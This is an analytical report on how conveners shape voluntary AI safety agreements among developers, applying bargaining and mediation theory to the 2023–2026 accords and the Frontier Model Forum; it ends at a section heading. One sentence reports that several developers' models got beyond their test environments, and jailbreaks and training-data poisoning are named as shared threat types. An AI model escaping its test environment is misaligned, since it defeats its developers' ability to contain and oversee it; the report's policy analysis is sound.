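# How the number and identity of conveners affects voluntary safety agreements among AI developers

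## Conveners and the safety agreements AI developers have signed

In autumn 2026, companies that build the most capable AI systems signed two voluntary safety agreements less than six weeks apart. A voluntary safety agreement is a shared public commitment on AI safety that no law obliges developers to sign. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came out of a lunch that US President Donald Trump gave for technology executives on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten company signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both agreements.

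AI developers compete for customers, staff and investors and rarely negotiate with one another unprompted, so a person or organization, called the convener, has to bring them together. The convener often also drafts, hosts or monitors the agreement. The convener's identity matters if it affects what an agreement requires, which companies join and whether they comply. The number of conveners also matters, because a developer that dislikes one convener's text may wait for another's.

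Voluntary safety agreements matter more in AI than in an industry with settled law. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the September 2026 accord is a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposes and on which Congress had deadlocked.

### What a convener does

"Convening" covers at least seven jobs. The first three are inviting the participants, which determines whose objections count; setting the agenda, which determines which subjects are discussed and which are postponed; and writing the draft. In some negotiations, a go-between also holds confidential information that developers would not readily show competitors, such as how each developer's model scored on a test of bioweapons knowledge. After the signing, a certifier may declare publicly whether a firm meets the agreed standard. The last two jobs are monitoring,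 which means checking conduct over time, and sanctioning, which means penalizing a firm for falling short, whether by expelling it, shaming it or excluding it from government contracts.

Hardly any convener of an AI agreement has done all seven. Several people shared the work on the White House accord of 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea began with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) traces it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat together at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped collect support among the guests. Five people familiar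 with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico, and two of them added that Huang and administration officials contributed to the text.

One developer drafted the accord, a supplier to that developer and its rivals did the canvassing, and the government provided the room, the date and a president's signature. The later jobs of certification, oversight and enforcement went largely unfilled. Each company is to hire its own external auditor to assess whether its safety controls work, so there is no common certifier. On the day of the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no announced means of enforcing it.

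Other conveners have left different gaps. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments invited the companies, settled the form of the promises and announced them, but left each company to write its own risk thresholds. The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* contains only a list of names and an email address for anyone who wants to join. The conference acts, at least publicly, as the agreement's registrar.

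The text of an agreement can also change after it is signed. The Canadian copy of the Paris Call asks for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The copies in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) add verification. The Dutch list of signatories, published a day after the Canadian one, adds three states (Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and omits one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. None of the three governments explains the differences, which may be clerical. Even so, whoever keeps the master copy of an agreement has some influence over what the signatories are recorded as having signed.

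### Six kinds of convener

Governments can pass laws, prosecute companies and buy their products, so their invitations carry more weight than those of other conveners. O'Brien and Miller say that President Joe Biden's administration brokered the American commitments of July 2023, the earliest of the agreements discussed here. When the European Commission convened the drafting of a code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2024 and 2025, the statute behind the code was already in force.

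A summit host's influence comes from the event itself. The date creates a deadline and the audience makes absence visible, but the host may have little or no legal authority over its guests. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the Seoul signatories, though neither the British nor the South Korean government regulated what those two developers did at home. A host can also be a private organisation, such as the Munich Security Conference, which runs a yearly meeting of heads of government, ministers and defence officials.

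Developers can also set up an industry body whose membership they control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the White House announced commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023 (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The other three companies, Amazon, Inflection and Meta, were not among the founders. An industry body has engineers who understand the subject, and its members may tell it things they would keep from a regulator, but it depends on those members for its budget.

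A multi-stakeholder non-profit brings companies together with researchers, campaigners and other outsiders. The best-known example in AI is the Partnership on AI, which Ee and O'Brien mention as a body the new forum would have to work alongside. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, uses open or formal procedures to agree technical standards. Its strength is that it publishes rules on who may comment, how objections are answered and when a draft becomes final. Standards bodies took an early interest in the AI commitments. In *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023), the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates standard-setting in the United States, highlighted the companies' pledge to work with standards bodies.

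A rival firm is the unusual convener on this list. Zuckerberg's part in the White House accord showed that one can fill the role, which might have seemed only a theoretical possibility before September 2026. A competitor can write a workable draft, probably a better-informed one than a civil servant could. But other developers have good reason to check that draft for terms that favor its writer, and they would be very unlikely to trust a competitor to hold their test results.

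These kinds overlap in practice. Macron acted as both head of state and summit host in November 2026, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly diplomatic gathering. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that about fifty people joined the discussion by video. Participants included the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whose government did not sign. The Canadian list of signatories includes four research and civil society groups, among them LawZero, the safety organisation of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Asking which of the seven jobs a convener does in a given case is therefore more useful than asking what sort of body it is.

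### Three problems an agreement may have to solve

Which jobs need doing depends on the obstacles to agreement. Game theorists, who study how people make decisions when the results also depend on what others do, distinguish several such obstacles, three of which matter here.

The mildest problem is matching one another's actions. Everyone gains if all do the same thing, and nobody cares much which. If OpenAI and Anthropic grade the severity of security incidents on the same scale, each can act on the other's warning immediately. If each has its own scale, both must translate during an emergency. Suppose a shared scale is worth 2 to each company and a mismatch is worth nothing. Once each expects the other to use a particular scale, neither gains by switching, so the agreement needs no enforcement. A convener only has to announce a scale that everybody hears about. A second convener who announces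 a different scale can leave the companies mismatched again.

Dividing the burden is harder. All the developers would rather have some agreement than none, but they disagree about which. A rule against publishing model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a model, would barely affect a developer that sells access through its own servers, but a developer that gives its models away would lose its chosen way of distributing them. Suppose one text is worth 3 to company A and 1 to company B, another is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and no agreement is worth 0 to both. Each company will hold out for the text it prefers. The choice of drafter starts to matter here because the first text proposed tends to frame the rest of the argument.

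A safety agreement can burden companies that had no part in negotiating it. When the White House announced its commitments in 2023, Michigan Public (2023) quoted the political economist Victor Menaldo, who thought that established firms could "game it to benefit them" while newcomers had no say. His complaint concerns who is invited and who drafts the text. A convener who invites only the seven largest firms may get a text quickly because the firms that would object are absent.

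The third problem is the temptation to break the agreement. If every developer promises to hold back a new model until outside testers have finished with it, one that skips the wait reaches customers weeks before the others. Suppose two developers each get 2 points if both wait and 1 if both skip. If only one skips, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each developer gets one point more by skipping, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0). So both skip and get 1 instead of 2, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Neither an announcement nor a fair draft solves it, because the developers can all sincerely want the agreement and still each do better by cheating. The payoffs have to change, which in practice requires someone to detect cheating and someone to penalize it.

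An agreement can still hold without an outside enforcer if developers deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future, because a company that cheats this year may find that nobody will cooperate with it next year. Trump appealed to something like this when he told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But this works only where companies can see what their rivals are doing, and much of what matters for AI safety happens inside a company before it releases anything. O'Brien and Miller noticed the same weakness in 2023, when some of that year's commitments called for third-party oversight of commercial AI systems without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

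Real agreements combine the three problems. The White House accord, for example, calls for each signatory to hire an external auditor. The companies need a common idea of what an audit covers, or the results will not be comparable. An audit of a given size is a greater burden for a small developer than for Google. And a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has an incentive to choose a lenient one. A convener who treats all of this as a matching problem, and stops once everyone has signed the same text, will have dealt with only the first problem.

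### The agreements from 2023 to 2026

The table below lists the main agreements. Company counts are as of signing unless the entry gives a later figure. Eight companies joined the White House commitments two months after the original seven, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

| Agreement | Date | Convener | Company signatories | Form |
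|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | US government under Biden | 7, then 8 more in September 2023 | List of promises on safety, security and trust |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Four developers | 4 founding members | Standing industry body |
| Munich elections accord | February 2024 | Munich Security Conference, as host | 20, later 27 names | Pledge on deceptive AI content in elections |
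| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | UK and South Korean governments, as summit hosts | 16 | Promise that each company will publish its own safety framework |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | European Commission | About 26 on the first list | Detailed code that helps signatories show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | September 2026 | US government as host, Meta's chief executive as main drafter | 6 | One page of principles on internal controls and audits |
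| Paris Call | November 2026 | French president | 10 on the Canadian list, 9 on the Dutch | Joint declaration of states and companies |

The table covers different kinds of arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum is an organisation with members and continuing work. The table includes it because its founders adopted shared aims when they set it up, such as finding best practices and enabling standardised evaluations. The EU Code is less voluntary than the others because the legal duties it spells out apply even to developers that decline to sign it.

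The number of signatories is a poor measure of a convener's influence. The Munich elections accord has the most, and its subject explains much of the length of the list. In February 2024, at the start of a year of national elections in many countries, technology companies promised at the conference to detect and label AI-generated audio, images and video that deceive voters, and to respond when such material spreads. This pledge needed the companies through which fakes spread, so TikTok, Snap and X are on the list, along with security firms such as McAfee and Trend Micro. The chip designer Arm and the tax-software company Intuit also signed, though the pledge probably required very little of them. Microsoft appears three times, counting its subsidiaries GitHub and LinkedIn, and TrueMedia is a non-profit. Perhaps a third of the 27 signatories trained large general-purpose models of their own.

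The conference provided a venue and a date for the accord. It had no authority over the companies and no specialist role in AI, and its only task with its list of signatories was to add new names. That may have been enough for the parts of the accord that resemble a matching problem, such as common technical signals that mark a picture as machine-made. But it gave no company a reason to take down profitable content that a competitor left up.

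An agreement can also attract more signatories by requiring little on the hardest subject. Ee and O'Brien point out that the 2023 White House commitments refer to releasing model weights "only when intended" but do not specify how a company should decide to release them. Meta already published the weights of some of its most advanced models, while most of the other signatories were far more reticent. All seven companies could accept the wording because it did not resolve this disagreement. A convener who had insisted on resolving it might have ended up with a stricter text and fewer signatories, or with no agreement.

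By late 2026, conveners also had to take one another into account. The Paris Call cites the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI in Evian, a session of the United Nations Security Council on 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It does not mention the six-week-old White House accord, which two of the Paris Call's signatories had also signed.

### Why the evidence has to come from other industries

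Seven agreements are too few to support a statistical comparison. They involve at least four kinds of convener, three subjects and several forms, so almost every agreement is the only one of its type. They are also not independent of each other. The Frontier Model Forum followed the first White House commitments by days, the British government presented the Seoul commitments as building on those White House commitments, and the Paris Call cites Seoul. Many companies signed several of the agreements.

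Even with more agreements to compare, the convener's effect would be hard to isolate, because conveners are not assigned at random. Governments convene developers when they are under pressure to act. The White House lunch took place after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had got beyond their test environments, and five weeks before midterm elections. Local anger about data centres was a problem for the president's party in those elections, Reuters explained in *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, published in The Jerusalem Post. If the six signatories tighten their controls, the cause could be the convener, the accord, or the same alarm that led to the lunch.

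Companies also choose which invitations to accept. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed the accord, as Stan reports. Microsoft then signed in Paris. It may have preferred Macron to Trump as a convener, preferred the Paris text, or disliked signing a page that Meta's chief executive had drafted. Or its lawyers may have needed more time to read the accord than the lunch allowed. Each explanation fits the facts, and one company's behaviour on two occasions is not enough to distinguish between them.

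To isolate a convener's effect, a researcher would want to assign conveners at random to the same firms negotiating over the same subject. Bargaining experiments come close to this by giving some groups a mediator and others none, or by varying what the mediator knows, and then comparing the deals. The stakes are small and the subjects are usually students, so the results are better evidence of mechanisms than of how large the effect would be among AI companies. Older industries provide evidence from real firms with more at stake. Standards bodies have decades of records on how membership and voting rules affect what firms agree to. In gene synthesis, garments and timber, rival codes coexisted long enough for researchers to compare their terms and sometimes their results.

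None of these industries closely resembles AI. The garment industry has thousands of factories, while there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. An inspector can walk through a factory or a forest, but someone checking an AI developer's promises needs access to models and computers that the developer controls. By the time they report their findings, the developer may have replaced the model. Evidence about how negotiators divide costs or choose among conveners therefore probably transfers better than evidence about monitoring, which depends heavily on what an outsider can see.

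## How a convener coordinates rivals and pools private information

A convener can get rivals to use a common scale for security incidents just by announcing one. Deciding whether to release a model is harder, because each developer's best choice depends on what its rival is about to do. Unlike a published text, a convener can give each developer private instructions coordinated with its rival's, and can collect facts that the developers would not show each other. Economists have worked out when a convener helps in each of these ways and when a second convener removes the benefit.

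### One convener, one draw

Suppose developers A and B have each finished a model that would benefit from more testing. Each can hold its model back or release it. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one releases, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both release, each gets 0, perhaps because the resulting accidents turn customers and regulators against both. This illustration applies the payoffs from the game of chicken in Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) to AI developers.

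In this game, a developer that expects its rival to release does better by holding, which gives it 2 rather than 0, but each developer would prefer the other to be the one that holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone, and this game has three. In two of them, one developer releases and gets 7 while the other holds and gets 2. In the third, each developer chooses at random, holding with a probability of two-thirds. If B does that, A expects 4.67 from holding (a two-thirds chance of 6 and a one-third chance of 2) and also 4.67 from releasing (a two-thirds chance of 7 and a one-third chance of 0), so A gains nothing by switching. Both holding is not an equilibrium, because either developer could then get 7 instead of 6 by releasing.

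A convener could pick, with equal probability, one of the three outcomes other than both developers releasing. It would then privately tell each developer what to do, without revealing what it told the other. This works only if each developer would choose to follow its instruction.

A developer told to release knows that its rival has been told to hold, because the convener never picks the outcome in which both release. Releasing yields 7 and holding would yield 6, so it obeys. A developer told to hold knows only that its rival is equally likely to have been told to hold or to release. Holding yields 6 or 2, an average of 4, while releasing would yield 7 or 0, an average of 3.5, so it also obeys. Over the three outcomes, each developer averages 5, compared with 4.67 when they choose at random on their own.

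Aumann called this a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of suggestions that each player does best to follow if the others follow theirs. The convener contributes a single random draw, which determines the suggestions to both developers. It cannot punish anyone, and it knows nothing about the developers that they do not already know.

The convener must also keep the full result of the draw private. If it announced a draw of "both hold", each developer would know that the other was holding and would release for a payoff of 7. With public announcements, the convener can only steer the developers among the three Nash equilibria, and no mixture of those gives both developers more than 4.67. Because a summit communiqué is public, it could not produce the gain from a private draw, though it can fix a common scale.

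The convener can raise the average payoff to at most 5.25, by picking "both hold" half the time and each of the lone releases a quarter of the time. A developer told to hold would then be indifferent between obeying and releasing, and would disobey if the convener picked "both hold" any more often. Getting both developers the 6 they would each receive from mutual restraint would require some penalty for releasing.

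The method fails in a true prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's example, a coin toss decides which of two players cooperates and which defects. Both would gain on average by following it, but the player told to cooperate always does better by defecting anyway. Whether a convener without power can help therefore depends on how bad a simultaneous release would be for developers. If a developer would rather join a reckless race than stay out of it, private advice will not restrain it.

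People also follow good advice less reliably than the expected payoffs imply. In *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024), subjects played a version of chicken with either a public or a private source of recommendations, chosen so that both offered the same expected payoff in equilibrium. How often subjects followed the recommendations varied significantly, both between the two sources and within each.

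### Two conveners who draw separately

In the next case, each developer has its own convener. The conveners draw independently, and each says "hold" two times in three. Each developer hears "hold" exactly as often as before, so nothing seems to have changed from its side, but the two instructions are no longer coordinated.

| Outcome | Payoffs to A and B | Chance with one convener | Chance with two separate conveners |
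|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 6 and 6 | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| Only A releases | 7 and 2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Only B releases | 2 and 7 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Both release | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Average for each developer | | 5 | 4.67 |

The average falls to 4.67, the same as when the developers chose at random without a convener, because an instruction from a convener who drew separately gives a developer no information about its rival.

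Both arrangements produce an average of two releases every three rounds. With one convener, the developers never release in the same round, while with two they do so in one round in nine. Both developers also hold more often with two conveners, so counting only the rounds of full restraint would make the second convener seem helpful. The payoffs cover only the developers, so if the harm from two simultaneous releases falls mostly on the public, the loss of a third of a point understates the damage.

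Having two conveners does harm in this example only because they draw separately. Two who share one draw do as well as one. Between those extremes, the loss is proportional to the chance that both developers release. Suppose each convener still says "hold" two times in three, but they coordinate enough that both developers release with probability r. Each developer then averages 5 − 3r, and obeying remains worthwhile as long as r is no more than one in nine. Halving r halves the loss. Rival conveners could therefore avoid most of the harm without merging, so long as they exchanged their plans before advising anybody.

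The calculation also assumes that each developer listens to only one convener, and that both developers know all the payoffs and play only once. A developer that heard from both conveners would have to decide which to follow, and would need to know which one its rival was following. Finally, the calculation assumes that the conveners treat the developers alike. If one convener always said "release" and the other always said "hold", the developers would never clash, but one would always get 2 and the other 7.

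No AI agreement signed since 2023 is publicly known to work through private instructions of this kind. The closest practical equivalent would be a convener who scheduled testing or release dates so that risky launches did not fall close together.

### Telling each side part of what the other said

So far we have assumed that the convener knows nothing the developers don't. In most negotiations, though, the parties hold private information and have reasons to lie about it. For example, a developer might exaggerate how close its next model is to completion in order to win lighter terms.

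*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two parties who dispute a resource, each of whom privately knows whether it is strong or weak. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) puts numbers on the model so that people can play it as a game. The resource is worth 100, but if talks fail, the parties fight and only 70 is left. A strong party takes all 70 from a weak one, while two parties of equal strength get 35 each. In one version of the game, each party has an even chance of being strong.

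A simple equal split does not keep the peace. A strong party expects 52.5 from fighting (an even chance of 70 or 35), which beats 50. Asking the parties how strong they are does not help by itself either, because a weak party would claim to be strong. The mediator in the model can neither impose a settlement nor check what it hears. It meets each party privately, asks for a report, and responds by a rule that everybody knows in advance:

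| Reports | The mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in favour of the strong party five times in eight, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, and walks out the other half |

A strong party that receives a proposal of 50–50 can't tell whether its rival is also strong or is a weak party whose weakness the mediator has concealed. Under the mediator's rule, the chances are four in seven that the rival is strong and three in seven that it is weak. Fighting would bring 35 against a strong rival and 70 against a weak one, which averages exactly 50, so the strong party accepts. If it had known that its rival was weak, it would have refused anything below 70.

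The rule also gives weak parties no reason to lie. A weak party that tells the truth expects a payoff of 43.75. If it claims to be strong, it sometimes gets 70 from another weak party, but it risks meeting a strong one and losing everything when the mediator leaves, so its expected payoff is still 43.75. The parties reach peace 87.5% of the time and fight only when both are strong and the mediator leaves.

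Direct talks do worse because a weak party cannot admit its weakness without its rival finding out. A strong rival then insists on 70, so an honest weak party gets only 40 on average. To keep weak parties from lying, talks between parties who claim strength must break down more often. With these numbers, the formulas in Hörner and colleagues give peace 80% of the time after the best honest exchange. Hörner and colleagues also find that the mediator does as well as an arbitrator who could enforce a decision. The arbitrator would order a split of 62.5 to 37.5 between a strong party and a weak one. The mediator cannot order a split, but reaches the same average by proposing sometimes 70 and sometimes 50 for the strong party.

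Mediation does not always outperform direct talks. When only one party in three is strong, a strong party offered a 50–50 split would bet that its rival was weak, so the mediator can no longer hide anything useful. Mediation and direct talks then both produce peace seven times in nine. Even in the favourable case, the mediator must keep its promise to walk out. Hörner and colleagues conclude that mediators who cannot commit to quitting are no more effective than direct talks. That condition could be hard for a summit host to meet after scheduling a signing ceremony.

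Casella and colleagues tested the model on 144 subjects in twelve sessions at Columbia University. A computer mediated, following the optimal rule, which the experimenters displayed on a screen. Confidentiality made people more honest. When half the parties were strong, weak subjects admitted their weakness to each other 31% of the time and to the computer 57% of the time. But peace was no more frequent with the computer mediator than in direct talks. When other subjects mediated without a binding rule, peace was about eight percentage points less frequent.

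The arithmetic above partly explains this. A strong party offered 50–50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak parties still pretend to be strong, the rival is more likely to be weak, and fighting becomes the better choice. Professional negotiators might do better than students, and an AI agreement would allow more time than a ninety-minute session. Still, a safety agreement would be fragile if it depended on almost perfect honesty from nearly everyone. The experiment is stronger evidence that confidentiality brings out information than that it leads to agreement.

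### When a go-between adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They prove that, in a broad class of bargaining games, when a mediator knows only what the parties tell her, any outcome she can bring about is one they could have reached by talking directly.

In their example, two countries dispute territory worth 1. Country 1 would win a war with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 0.1. Fighting would cost country 2 either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only country 2 knows which. Country 1 makes one demand. It can ask for 0.5, which country 2 will accept in either case, or for 0.9, which country 2 will accept only if its costs are high. The larger demand yields 0.6 on average, so country 1 makes it, and war breaks out half the time.

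Now a mediator asks country 2 about its costs. If she passes on the answer, a high-cost country 2 gets 0.1 by telling the truth and 0.5 by pretending that its costs are low, so it pretends. If she keeps the answer to herself, country 2 can safely be honest, but country 1 learns nothing and makes the same demand as before. Fey and Ramsay show that this problem remains however many meetings are held, public or private, and whatever the mediator prefers. Whether the parties would believe a biased mediator is a separate question.

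The two results diverge because they concern different kinds of private information, as Hörner and colleagues themselves explain. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each country privately knows its own cost of fighting. Country 2's costs don't affect what country 1 would get from a war, so hiding them from country 1 doesn't change which settlements it would accept. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, each party privately knows its own strength, which affects what its rival would get by fighting. A mediator can therefore make a settlement acceptable by leaving a party unsure of its rival's strength.

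In both cases, the mediator has no information of her own and cannot verify a report, and either party can always refuse a settlement. Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers bargaining over directly opposed interests. It is consistent with Aumann's example, since Fey and Ramsay note that mediators can help in games that offer opportunities for coordination.

For AI developers, the distinction separates two kinds of question a convener might ask. The first is how much a three-month delay would cost a developer. That cost is mostly private, and every developer has a reason to exaggerate it to the convener, just as it would to a rival. The second is how capable a developer's unreleased model is. That capability affects how a rival would fare if talks failed and everyone rushed to market, so a convener who only partly revealed the answers might make a difference. Many real secrets will have elements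 of both. Both theoretical models have only two parties, fewer than any of the AI agreements.

A mediator with her own source of information avoids this problem. Fey and Ramsay cite the American official Robert Gates's 1990 mission to India and Pakistan, in which he used US intelligence and war games to persuade each side that a war would go badly for it. They also cite work by Burcu Savun in which the predicted chance of success rose from about 1% for mediators without independent information to about 40% for those with the most. That comparison probably overstates the effect of information somewhat, because Savun measured it by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances with the disputants, which also give the mediator leverage.

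Fey and Ramsay tested the theorem on records of 688 crises between 1937 and 1984. Arbitration and conciliation made disputes significantly more likely to end, but go-betweens with no earlier fact-finding to draw on had no significant effect. Their estimated effect was still positive and more than half as large as that of arbitration and conciliation, but the margin of error was wide. The records are therefore consistent with the theorem but don't rule out a moderate benefit from go-betweens. For AI, this implies that a convener who has tested the models, or can get somebody to test them, is in a much better position than one who passes on what developers say about themselves.

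### What competition law leaves for an intermediary to do

Fey and Ramsay allow that a go-between can also make talks possible when the parties cannot meet. Norway provided cover for secret talks between Israelis and Palestinians before the Oslo accords, when direct negotiation was politically dangerous for the Israeli government. AI developers can meet, but competition law makes some conversations between them risky.

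Competition (or antitrust) law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies four dangers for collaborating laboratories: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up the market and sharing competitively sensitive information. Safety work can raise several of these dangers. An agreement to pause development once a model crosses a danger threshold restricts output, whatever its motive. A laboratory that describes frankly what an unreleased model can do also reveals to competitors what it is about to sell. Sharing a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards seems much less legally risky, since it reveals little about prices or launch plans.

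It is unclear how far the law forbids such work, and Felstead argues that the uncertainty itself is a deterrent. A company's lawyers may advise against a meeting that a court would have found harmless, because an investigation alone would be expensive. In guidelines issued in 2000, the two US competition agencies recognised that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit, but those guidelines were in force only until 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits.

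An intermediary can agree with the companies' lawyers beforehand on which subjects are in scope, remove commercial details from a report before passing it on, and keep a record of what it circulated. Engineers at rival companies then do not need to speak to each other. This lowers the antitrust risk but does not give the companies immunity, because information passed through an intermediary can still help rivals collude.

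Cartels have used intermediaries too. Sugaya's *The Characterization of the Limit Correlated Equilibrium Payoff Set with General Monitoring* uses the firm AC-Treuhand as a real example of a mediator. It organised meetings of cartel members, distributed the agreed market shares, collected and verified data, calculated who had deviated and calmed disputes. The convener of a safety agreement would do many of the same things. Even Aumann's convener looks suspicious by comparison, since in two rounds out of three it arranges for exactly one of two competitors to bring a product to market. A safety convener differs from a cartel's intermediary in its subject matter, which an authority can judge only if it can find out what the convener handled.

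### The Frontier Model Forum as a pool of information

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, is the clearest attempt to coordinate rival AI developers and pool their private information. Felstead lists six members as of November 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord in 2026, or any Chinese developer. The Forum is a non-profit through which members work on an AI Safety Fund that supports independent research.

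Sharing information was part of the Frontier Model Forum's mandate from the start, but the rules took about twenty months to settle. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the members signed an agreement in March 2025, after the Forum had spent a year working with their experts and lawyers to define its scope and arrange legal protection. Only members could take part at that stage. The agreement covers three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data; threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

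The theory suggests that some of these should be easier to share than others. Reporting a jailbreak does a developer little harm beyond some embarrassment, and its rivals may have the same weakness. Sharing jailbreaks is therefore close to a matching problem, and a secure mailbox and a common format help a great deal. Reporting a dangerous capability, however, also shows competitors how far ahead a developer is. Hörner and colleagues' mediator might be useful for this kind of secret. The Forum could, for instance, warn members that one of them had seen a model pass a certain threshold, without naming that member. Nothing it has announced shows that it does this, or that it could stop working with members who misled it. By its accounts, companies supply the information about their own models, so the Forum lacks the independent knowledge that Fey and Ramsay consider essential in bargaining.

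Evidence that members use the agreement comes almost entirely from the Forum. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It says its legal and technical arrangements protected intellectual property and ensured compliance with antitrust law. The update does not include the number of reports, a breakdown by company or an example of a decision that changed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing working jailbreaks would defeat the agreement's purpose. But the total number of reports would reveal little sensitive information, and without it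 outsiders cannot tell how often members share information. Felstead had already noted that few details were public.

One use of the channel became public in April 2026, when Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum about Chinese competitors that extracted results from the three companies' models to improve their own. This shows that rivals can use the channel to share current intelligence. But it is an especially easy case, because all three companies lose money to the same outsiders and none has to admit a failing of its own. It is not evidence that members are equally open about what their unreleased models can do.

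In the February 2026 update, the Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and to build further channels to governments where needed. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) separated information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warned that a mechanism that confuses the three may serve none of their purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop two days later, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, while sharing is continuous and runs in several directions. The Frontier Model Forum also describes developers voluntarily briefing an agency on a new capability or on early findings from their own tests.

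Separating confidential sharing from formal reporting makes sense because developers will tell a confidential group things that they would not put in a formal report to a regulator. The separation also suits the members, who keep control of what they share voluntarily. A convener that wanted both frankness and accountability would need both mechanisms, and probably a rule for when a shared warning becomes a reportable incident.

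By September 2026 three of the Forum's members had also begun to deal with one another directly. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that safety partnerships with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been active for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The three were reportedly working on a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers and investment firms (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. They plan to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The laboratories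 had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they aim to launch it without government oversight in late 2026 or early 2027.

These talks suggest that fear of competition law did not stop the largest developers from meeting when they wanted something badly enough, but the talks do not show that the legal risk had gone. A competition authority has more to examine in an industry standards body that three leading firms designed among themselves than in a list of jailbreaks.

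They would also leave the same three companies with two conveners. If the new authority and the Forum pass warnings to each other, having a second body need not do much harm, for the same reason that two conveners who share a draw do as well as one. The risk is greater if each keeps its reports confidential from the other. A developer might then tell the Forum about a dangerous capability while the authority, unaware of it, approved a rival's plan to release a model with the same flaw.

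## Whether a convener must be neutral

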